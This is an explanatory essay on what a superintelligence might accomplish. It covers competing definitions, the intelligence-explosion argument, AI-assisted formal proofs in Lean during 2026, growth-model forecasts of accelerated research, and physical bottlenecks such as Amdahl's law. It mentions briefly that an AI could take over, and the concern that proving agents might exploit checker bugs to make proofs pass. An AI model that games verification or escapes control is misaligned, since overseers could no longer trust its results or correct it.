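# The world after superintelligence: faster science in mathematics, physics and medicine, and the problem of predicting what would be built

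## What is meant by superintelligence and by the world after it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, probably a computer system, that far exceeds the best people in almost every field of thought. Much of the writing about it concerns whether it can be built and whether it would be safe. A smaller body of work is about what machines would discover and build if they did nearly all scientific thinking, and did it better than people.

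The question is hard to answer partly because research depends on more than thinking. A cell culture, for example, doesn't grow faster when the biologist is cleverer. Anyone who tries to name the inventions of a superintelligence is also, by definition, less inventive than it is. Writers add to the difficulty by using "superintelligence", "AGI" and "powerful AI" for quite different machines.

### Superintelligence, human-level AI and powerful AI

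The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he has in mind include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a mass of cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. Both can do things that no individual can, but neither is an intellect, and both perform far worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

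Bostrom later included groups in his definition of superintelligence. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists speed, collective and quality superintelligence. These are, roughly, a mind that thinks much faster than a person, a very large number of minds working together, and a mind that thinks better. Bostrom's 2014 book, as cited on the EA Forum, defines the collective form as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system over a wide range of general tasks. Today's scientific community does not meet this definition, because it is one of the existing systems that a collective superintelligence would have to far outperform.

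Superintelligence is a much higher bar than human-level AI. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance within a domain as subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman or optimal. He calls a system superintelligent only if it is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. He includes "optimal" because some tasks have a ceiling. At tic-tac-toe, for example, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, usually refers to AI near the human level. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses the term for a system that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

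Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives it these properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It has every tool that a person working at a computer has, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet. With these it can order materials or direct experiments, more skilfully than the most capable people.
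3. It works by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies. Each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software holds it up.
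6. The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A copy running at 100 times human speed would do a year of thinking in under four days; at 10 times, it would need about five weeks. Each copy falls somewhat short of Bostrom's standard, because Amodei compares it to a Nobel laureate in most fields, while Bostrom requires something far beyond the laureate in practically all of them. Together, the copies come close to what Bostrom calls speed and collective superintelligence. How close depends on how much they duplicate one another's work, since a million researchers who all did the same work would achieve little more than one.

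### The intelligence explosion

The idea that human-level machines would lead quickly to superhuman ones goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

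Good's premises imply that machines will keep improving, but not how fast, because they don't specify how much better each machine is than its designer or how long each round of design takes. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, assumed for one type of scenario that each cycle is faster than the one before, so that the process goes from roughly human level to radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours. If the first cycle takes a year and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, any number of cycles fits inside two years, whereas ten cycles of a year each take ten years. If each new machine is only slightly better than the last, by a margin that keeps shrinking, even a great many fast cycles may not produce a machine much better than the first. Bostrom also allowed for a more gradual transition, though he thought going from human level to superintelligence would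 probably take much less time than reaching human level.

An intelligence explosion is growth in the ability of AI itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse use "technology explosion" for the rapid growth of technology in general once AI does research in every field. One could happen without much of the other. AI systems might improve themselves enormously while clinical trials still took years, and systems that stopped improving at the level of a good scientist might transform technology if there were enough of them. Good did not list what the later machines would produce, asking, "Who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He wrote this nearly thirty years before Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* made superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity.

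### Whether superintelligence is already here

By December 2026 AI systems were doing first-rate original mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found working with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Large teams of AI agents, copies of a model that work through long tasks by themselves, had also become ordinary tools. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents took eleven days to turn a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code that a computer can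 check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London held a five-year grant to do the same job. AI agents were also strong at software, and spent part of 2026 finding faults in the programs that mathematicians use to check proofs.

Noah Smith, who writes about economics, thinks superintelligence already exists. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an essay on his blog Noahpinion, he says that computers in 2021 had superhuman memory and calculating speed, but people didn't call this intelligence because it was so narrow. Computers still lacked language, pattern recognition and conceptual reasoning. Language models added these at roughly the human level, which Smith argues is enough for superintelligence when combined with the older abilities. Unlike any person, the combined system can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, hold expertise in every subject at once, and work on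 a theorem without sleep.

He concedes that AI is "jagged", or much better at some tasks than at others, but denies that this undermines his argument. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and rabbits tell sounds apart more finely, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. He also thinks AI may never get much better than people at judgement, taste and intuition, because people may already be close to the best possible with sparse data. Terence Tao, for example, sounds superhuman when he discusses mathematics but like a fairly bright ordinary man when he discusses where to have lunch.

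Smith's systems do not meet Bostrom's definition, because Smith concedes that they only match people in judgement, so they are not much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. His best reply is his speculation that human judgement may be near a ceiling. If it is, a system that matches it is near optimal and would count as superintelligent under Yudkowsky's wording. But nobody has proved that such a limit exists for choosing a research problem, in the way that anyone can prove that perfect play at tic-tac-toe ends in a draw. Smith's evidence is mostly that chatbots improved at mathematics and code without coming to feel much cleverer in conversation.

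In Smith's usage, "superintelligence" would mean a system that far exceeds every person in some abilities and roughly matches people in much of the rest. This fairly describes something real, but it would also mean that the world after superintelligence is already here, and Smith himself writes that it is "not clear yet" whether AI is supercharging science. Bostrom's sense is more useful for asking what happens when machines surpass people at all of research, including choosing the problems. Under his definition, the achievements of 2026 are evidence about an early stage.

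### Conditional forecasting

People who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, or whether it will, can still argue productively about what it would do. They can assume that the systems exist and estimate how likely each outcome would be given that assumption. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he set the timing aside and asked what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse start instead from AI that can meaningfully substitute for human research labour, and reason from there to how fast technology would advance.

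Bostrom's two papers show what this saves. In 1998 he tried to date the hardware for a human-level machine. If the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, he calculated, the best supercomputers would match it between 2004 and 2008; if it performs 10¹⁷, between 2015 and 2024. A thousandfold uncertainty about neurons moved the date by a decade or more, and the software was a separate problem. In 2009 he gave no date at all, and wrote that the wait might be a couple of decades or might be centuries. The same short essay nonetheless lists technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly, among them molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology, self-replicating space probes and "uploading", which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. A critic can attack that list on grounds of physics or engineering without holding any view about the date. (Later writers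 pushed such lists to their limit with the notion of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has nearly all the abilities that physical law allows.)

The cost is that "the systems exist" covers many different histories, and a conditional forecast averages over them:

P(outcome | systems) = sum over routes of P(outcome | systems, route) × P(route | systems)

Who controls the systems may matter more to a patient than how intelligent they are. For example, a disease might have a 90 per cent chance of being cured within ten years if thousands of laboratories have the systems, but a 30 per cent chance if one government keeps them for weapons work. These numbers are invented. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the overall forecast is 60 per cent, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

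MacAskill and Moorhouse count takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of the period, along with takeover by the AI itself. They also point out that some problems arrive before superintelligence is there to help, and that some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand. A forecaster who starts from the day the systems are switched on will miss all of this. Amodei's essay describes what the world might look like if powerful AI exists and, as he says explicitly, everything goes right. Quoting his forecasts as plain predictions leaves out that second condition.

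Superintelligence may also not arrive on a single day. AI systems already prove unsolved theorems, which is part of the first property on Amodei's list, but other items may come years apart. A forecast for "five to ten years after" superintelligence then has no obvious starting point, and a good share of the discoveries a forecaster would credit to the years after full superintelligence may be made in the years just before it.

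### Formal proof and Lean

Nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence, but people can check what present systems produce. In mathematics they can do so with unusual certainty by using a formal proof, which is written in a computer language with every step included so that a program can confirm it. An ordinary mathematical paper leaves out steps that an expert reader can fill in. In a formal proof, according to Lean's official tutorial, each inference and each step of a calculation must rest on earlier definitions and theorems, and ultimately on axioms, the few statements that mathematicians accept without proof. Verifying a formal proof is therefore mechanical, although finding a proof can take years of inspiration.

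Lean is the most widely used of these languages among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013, and its users maintain a shared library called Mathlib, which by the count of Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, holds over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics. A very small theorem in Lean takes two lines:

```
theorem two_plus_two : 2 + 2 = 4 :=
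  rfl
```

The first line gives the statement and its name, and the second gives the proof. The word "rfl", short for reflexivity, means that the two sides are the same once the arithmetic is done. Lean checks this and accepts the proof. If the 4 were changed to a 5, Lean would reject it. A small core program called the kernel makes the final decision, and it applies the same rules whether the author is a professor, a student or an AI system, so nobody has to trust the author.

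The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what people take it to mean. Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written something false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but will accept no proof of it, so this mistake would be noticed. A mistake that turns a hard theorem into an easy one would not be exposed this way, because Lean would accept a proof of the easy theorem.

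The risk grows with longer definitions. The company Axiom had its AI system formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a famously enormous theorem. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

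The checking program can also have faults. AI agents found several in Lean's kernel during 2026, and some users worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Joachim Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The main defence is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. A newer defence is a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked it, so some trust is still needed, though far less than a referee places in an author.

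When Alpöge's 17 million lines of code appeared, Lean's users took about a day to compile them, confirm with two independent tools that they proved Mathlib's vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and run the proof through several checkers. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community declares full confidence in the result and looks forward to the work that will explain the proof's new ideas.

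## The argument for a century of technological progress in a decade

The most detailed argument that AI would greatly speed up technology is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. They argue that the research effort of AI systems is growing far faster than that of people, and will at some point match and then far exceed it. More effort produces more technology, though with diminishing returns. They calculate that, even with a generous allowance for those returns, the extra effort would be enough to fit a hundred years of ordinary progress into ten. The ten years would begin soon after AI matched human researchers. They call this outcome likely unless people agree to slow down.

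### The last century, compressed

To convey the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and inventions made between 1925 and 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. An aircraft crosses the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. If politics also ran ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose his reply to Khrushchev. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course.

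MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up while people and their institutions do not. They compare it to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If every process sped up equally, people would think and argue ten times faster too, and history would only happen faster. Some institutional delays are written into rules. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held its meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

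The thought experiment describes what such a decade would be like. The evidence that one could happen has to come from the growth rates.

### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. They estimate its growth from two trends. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance had fallen about tenfold a year. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of running copies of an equally good model to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by at most 4 per cent a year.

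The claim that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort is based on annual increases of 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent. At those rates, AI effort would double every eleven weeks and human effort every eighteen years, so the ratio of doubling times is about 80.

AI research can grow quickly and still add little to total research effort while it is small. Suppose AI contributes 1 per cent as much research as people do, and its contribution grows 25-fold a year. Total effort rises by 28 per cent in the first year, reaches seven times its original level after two years, and passes 150 times after three. The argument therefore depends heavily on AI reaching parity with human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think is likely within two decades and possible much sooner.

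The argument does not depend on research effort continuing to grow 25-fold a year after parity. In the conservative scenario, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Efficiency still grows 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold over the decade. The conservative case therefore requires only that the number of AI systems doing research keeps growing after they have become as good as people, without an intelligence explosion.

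### Duplicated work and harder ideas

Ten million times the effort would not produce ten million times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The argument uses a value of 0.75, so a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. The exponent β (beta), set at 2.4, allows for "fishing out": people find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. With these values, each time the level of technology doubles, the same percentage growth takes about nine times as much research effort.

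The evidence that ideas get harder to find comes mainly from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite their estimate that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) expresses the same finding as a rate, with research productivity halving every 13 years, so that effort must double in that time to keep progress constant. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that effort actually grew by 4.3 per cent a year, doubling about every 16 years, which is slightly slower than required.

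These figures can't show how much of the decline comes from ideas getting harder to find and how much from duplication. Bloom and his colleagues estimate β at 3.1 if there is no duplication (λ = 1) and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio of λ to β is nearly the same in both cases, and we can learn little else from the data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) make a deeper criticism in *Estimating Idea Production*, which is that the estimate for the whole economy holds only if research effort, as Bloom and his colleagues measure it, drives productivity, with λ well above zero. They find nothing in Bloom's paper or its data to support that assumption, so anyone who accepts it needs independent reasons.

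If this criticism is right and measured effort has little to do with progress, ideas may not be getting harder to find, but a large increase in AI effort might not speed up progress much either. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite other work suggesting that λ is above 0.5, and a finding that about half of the apparent duplication reflects a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession grew. That fall would not affect copies of an AI system, so λ could be closer to 1 for them. But it could be lower if copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas.

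### How much effort a century of progress takes

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds up progress over time in an equation nearly identical to this one, and finds that the level technology reaches depends only on its starting level and the running total of S^λ. Two histories with the same starting level and the same total therefore end at the same level, even if one takes a hundred years and the other ten. β affects how high that level is, but not whether the two histories reach the same one.

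Suppose human research effort would have grown 4 per cent a year for the next century, and call today's effort 1. With no duplication (λ = 1), the calculation is:

1. Effort after t years is e^(0.04t).
2. The total over a century is (e⁴ − 1) ÷ 0.04, or about 1,340 years' worth of today's effort.
3. To fit that into ten years, effort must run at 134 times today's level throughout.

If output rises only with the square root of effort (λ = 0.5), the century's total is (e² − 1) ÷ 0.02, or about 319 times today's annual output. Producing that in ten years takes about 32 times today's output each year, which requires 32², or about 1,000, times today's effort.

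Both figures assume that effort jumps to the new level on the first day and stays there. If it starts at today's level and grows steadily, it has to end much higher:

| λ | Constant effort for ten years | Effort in year ten, if growth is steady | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134× | about 900× | 2.0× |
| 0.75 | about 250× | about 2,700× | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | about 1,000× | about 27,000× | 2.8× |
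| 0.25 | about 87,000× | about 32 million× | 5.6× |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 to calculate the level that effort must reach by the end of the decade. Effort first jumps 21.5-fold, enough to make progress ten times faster at once, and then grows 40 per cent a year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, for a total increase of about 620-fold. The 40 per cent rate is slightly too low, because ten years of 4 per cent growth compound to 48 per cent. At that annual rate, effort would rise about 1,100-fold. Without the initial jump, they estimate that effort must grow around 100 per cent a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over the decade, whereas the table gives 120 per cent and 2,700-fold.

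The 1,000-fold figure allows for duplicated work and for new ideas getting harder to find, but not for the experiments and equipment that research needs. Including these adds another factor of ten, making 10,000-fold. The paper's equation gives roughly this extra factor if thinking accounts for 70 per cent of the input to research, which is about labour's share of research spending, and the physical inputs do not grow.

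These corrections are small beside the ten million-fold growth of the conservative scenario, which MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate would bring more than three hundred years of progress in the decade. (When summing up, they give ten billion-fold as the low end of their projections, a thousand times higher than the conservative scenario.) The value of λ matters far more than these corrections. If it is 0.25, even ten million-fold growth brings less than a century of progress. They also concede in a footnote that the result depends on the equation used. In a different equation, researchers gradually run out of work that can proceed in parallel, and the same ten million-fold effort makes progress only about thirteen times faster, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. They write that the case then "no longer seems clear".

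The equation also gives "a century of progress" a narrow meaning. A is total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. In the model it grows 1.25 per cent a year, so a century multiplies it by about 3.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over all fields, and they say a century's worth could arrive with no progress in medicine if mathematics and computer science advanced enough. Few people would say the last century had brought a century of progress if it had produced neither penicillin nor the contraceptive pill. But their starting point is also demanding, because it assumes that human research effort will keep growing at 4 per cent a year, and it may not. If it grew only 1 per cent a year, and no work were duplicated, 17 times today's effort would be enough to match the century.

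### Whether AI effort can be counted in human units

MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort by what it contributes, but estimate its growth by counting copies. They call this step reasonable but acknowledge room for disagreement. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that if effort is a single quantity, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar example themselves. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. They use the game to show how much greater ability is worth, but it also suggests that adding more people can't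 replace that ability.

Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. Because the tasks complement one another, the human ones eventually hold everything up. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, then even with unlimited copies output cannot exceed the output of the human researchers alone multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − a))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

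where σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. If research in general behaved like this, automating half of the tasks would raise output at most sixfold, and automating 90 per cent would raise it at most 370-fold. A 1,000-fold increase would require AI to do at least 93 per cent of the tasks, and a 10,000-fold increase at least 97 per cent. The answer is very sensitive to σ, which nobody knows well. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, automating 90 per cent would raise output only tenfold.

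Counting copies may also understate what AI could do. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that models which multiply computing power by efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of workers grows but their ability stays fixed. AI systems could also do research that makes them more intelligent, and the fastest path would presumably combine the two, so he treats such models as something of a lower bound.

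The objection therefore matters most before AI reaches parity with human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, and by then each copy is more capable than a first-year student. But "almost all" has to mean about 97 per cent or more, and a forecaster who declares parity at 80 per cent will expect far too much from the copies.

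### What the data of 2026 imply

Computing power has grown at close to the assumed rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI computing power has grown somewhat faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

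The tenfold annual gain in efficiency looks too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse take it from prices, which fall partly because hardware gets cheaper, and they count that hardware gain again in the growth of computing power. Prices are also an erratic guide, since Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Tadepalli cites an estimate of about 3.2-fold a year that excludes hardware gains, and he gets about 2.5-fold when he pools it with three estimates based on training. MacAskill and Moorhouse also support their figure with a rough rule that doubling effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) halves the cost of running a model. But in a footnote they derive a rule for language models in which halving the cost takes a fourfold increase. Under that rule, tenfold growth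 in effective training compute would improve efficiency only about 3.2-fold, the same as the estimate without hardware gains.

If efficiency grows 2.5- to 3.2-fold a year and computing power 2.5-fold, AI effort grows six- to eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a lower figure from a more direct measure, which combines chip sales with an index of how well chips run AI agents. It finds that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the index leaves out gains from models that do the same job with less computation, those gains would add to the 4.6-fold growth.

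Even so, 4.6-fold growth is close to the fivefold growth of the conservative scenario and about twice the 2.2-fold growth required for the argument to hold when λ is 0.75. The headline growth rate of 25-fold was probably wrong, but the conclusion did not depend on it. The lower rate does change the timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, which would overtake the world's ten million human researchers in three years at 4.6-fold growth, rather than about seventeen months at 25-fold.

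Data on research output are much harder to use. Tadepalli notes that AI companies report that their systems speed up their own research, but each reports different statistics. Anthropic has divided its model development work into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals. The best public series comes from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days, compared with the seven months that MacAskill and Moorhouse cited. This supports their expectation that parity could come soon, but does not show how many researchers an AI system is worth.

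Tadepalli also uses these data to ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement with no extra chips or staff. It does so in 49 per cent of his simulations, close to the "roughly even chance" that MacAskill and Moorhouse gave. He warns against reading the figure as a probability. Slow growth in efficiency is the more likely obstacle, and it is also his most uncertain input.

The weakest assumption about growth is that it will last ten years. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so researchers will have to compete with everyone else for chips. Spending also can't keep rising at its present rate. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept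 quadrupling every year, it would exceed the output of today's world economy in about six years. A decade of fast growth therefore needs either much larger gains in efficiency or a much larger economy.

### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the next stage to be an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained expansion of physical production that would make the economy much larger. Until now, machines have needed people to work alongside them, so adding machines without adding workers has brought less and less extra output. If AI can direct the work and robots can do it, that limit disappears. Robots could mine materials, build factories and power stations, and make more robots and the chips to run more AI.

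They estimate the speed in two ways. The first assumes that a set of automated factories can build an equal set in two years, and that three quarters of them are always building factories. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles in about two and a half years. The second starts from the price of a humanoid robot, about $100,000. A robot that runs nearly around the clock works about five times the hours of an employee. If the employee earned $50,000 a year, the robot would do $250,000 worth of work a year, less perhaps $25,000 in running costs, and would pay for itself in under six months.

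The second estimate assumes that the robot can already do the job and that wages stay constant as many robots enter the market. It also measures how soon a buyer recovers the money, not how soon a factory can deliver another robot. Construction is currently slower. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, even with AI companies willing to pay almost anything for speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that growth would start gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. As evidence that much faster growth is physically possible, they point to fruit flies, which have brains, digestive systems and limbs and can still double their total mass in under a week. Nobody has designed a machine that does anything similar from raw materials.

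Energy would not stop the expansion early. Solar panels covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans could supply a hundred times as much energy as people use now. Materials would be harder to supply. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that those panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits come to less than 7 billion. Closing that gap would require mining rock that is too poor to be profitable today or designing panels that use less copper, so this part of the industrial explosion depends on the technology explosion first improving mining or panels.

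## What would limit research once thinking is cheap

MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the research effort required by ten to allow for experiments and equipment, but a single factor for all of science hides large differences between fields. A proof needs no equipment, while a study of ageing may need decades of waiting. In most fields, unlimited thinking would make some steps of research much faster and leave others almost unchanged. The steps that speed up least, called bottlenecks, would set the pace of the whole.

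### Amdahl's law

The effect of a bottleneck has an exact formula. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the argument behind it in 1967, when he asked how much a program gains from running on many processors at once. If a share p of the time a job takes can go s times faster, and the rest can't go any faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks. People spend 90 of them reading, planning, coding and analysing, and the other 10 waiting for cells to grow. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 weeks, which is about 5.3 times faster. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes 10 weeks, so it can't go more than ten times faster, however intelligent the AI is.

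| Share of the time that can go faster | That share goes 10× faster | 100× faster | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

If thinking in the 100-week project were already 100 times faster, making it instantaneous would speed up the project by less than a tenth. Once thinking takes no time, halving the wait for the cells would double the speed of the whole project. Tadepalli's formula gives the same limits when no task can substitute for another.

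### Insight as the slow step

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to people who direct AI systems. The model centers on the share of a task's decisions that are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. A person has to make those decisions, check the output, correct errors and divide up the work. In the model, the effort for each of these grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better AI therefore reduces the human effort per task, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort, unless the AI can do the whole task alone. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions, and that AI that kept learning while it worked could violate them.

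Liang argues that insight is the part of science that is hard to speed up. Each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before, so adding AI agents can't speed up the sequence. If about 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine and 10 per cent is insight, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to about tenfold. Liang thinks this explains why Amodei expects a century of biological progress to take five to ten years rather than five to ten months.

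Liang assumes the 90/10 split and offers no measurement of it. Its agreement with Amodei's forecast is weak evidence, since a different split would have given a different answer. The agreement is also loose. A tenfold gain requires routine work to take no time at all, but Liang calls a tenfold speed-up of that work plausible, which would make research as a whole 5.3 times faster. The century would then take 19 years. Finishing in five years would need a split of at least 95/5, even if routine work took no time. The law also requires shares of elapsed time, and Liang gives shares of labour. The two can differ, since ten technicians running assays side by side do ten weeks of labour in one week.

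Insight may not be the slow step either. Liang concedes that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of insights in a few days, because faster thinking speeds up a chain of thoughts even if running more copies of the system doesn't. Much of the work that Liang calls routine, such as running assays and screening compounds, includes physical waiting that faster thinking doesn't shorten. As an invented example, suppose that insight takes 10 per cent of research time, other work at a computer 60 per cent and physical waiting 30 per cent. If AI does the first two 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only 3.3 times faster, and insight takes less than 1 per cent of the remaining time.

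Amdahl's law also describes a single job of fixed size. Liang mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, by which extra processors can do a larger job in the same time. A laboratory that can't finish one project sooner might run a hundred at once, and science would advance faster where the projects don't depend on one another's results.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei discusses the physical limits directly. Economists ask how much output rises when a producer adds a little more of one input. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring pilots. He proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He guesses that five factors would limit it:

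1. The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and so do conversations with people. Many experiments also have to happen in sequence, because each builds on the last.
2. Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
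4. Constraints from people. Laws, habits and governments slow down technologies that work. Amodei's examples are nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Chaos severely limits prediction because small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. But controlling a system doesn't always require a long forecast. A pilot can fly through turbulence by correcting for each gust as it comes.

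Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time. AI might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn, design instruments to collect missing data, or help improve the clinical trial system. Of these factors, only the physical laws are absolute limits. He says the key question is how fast this would happen and in what order.

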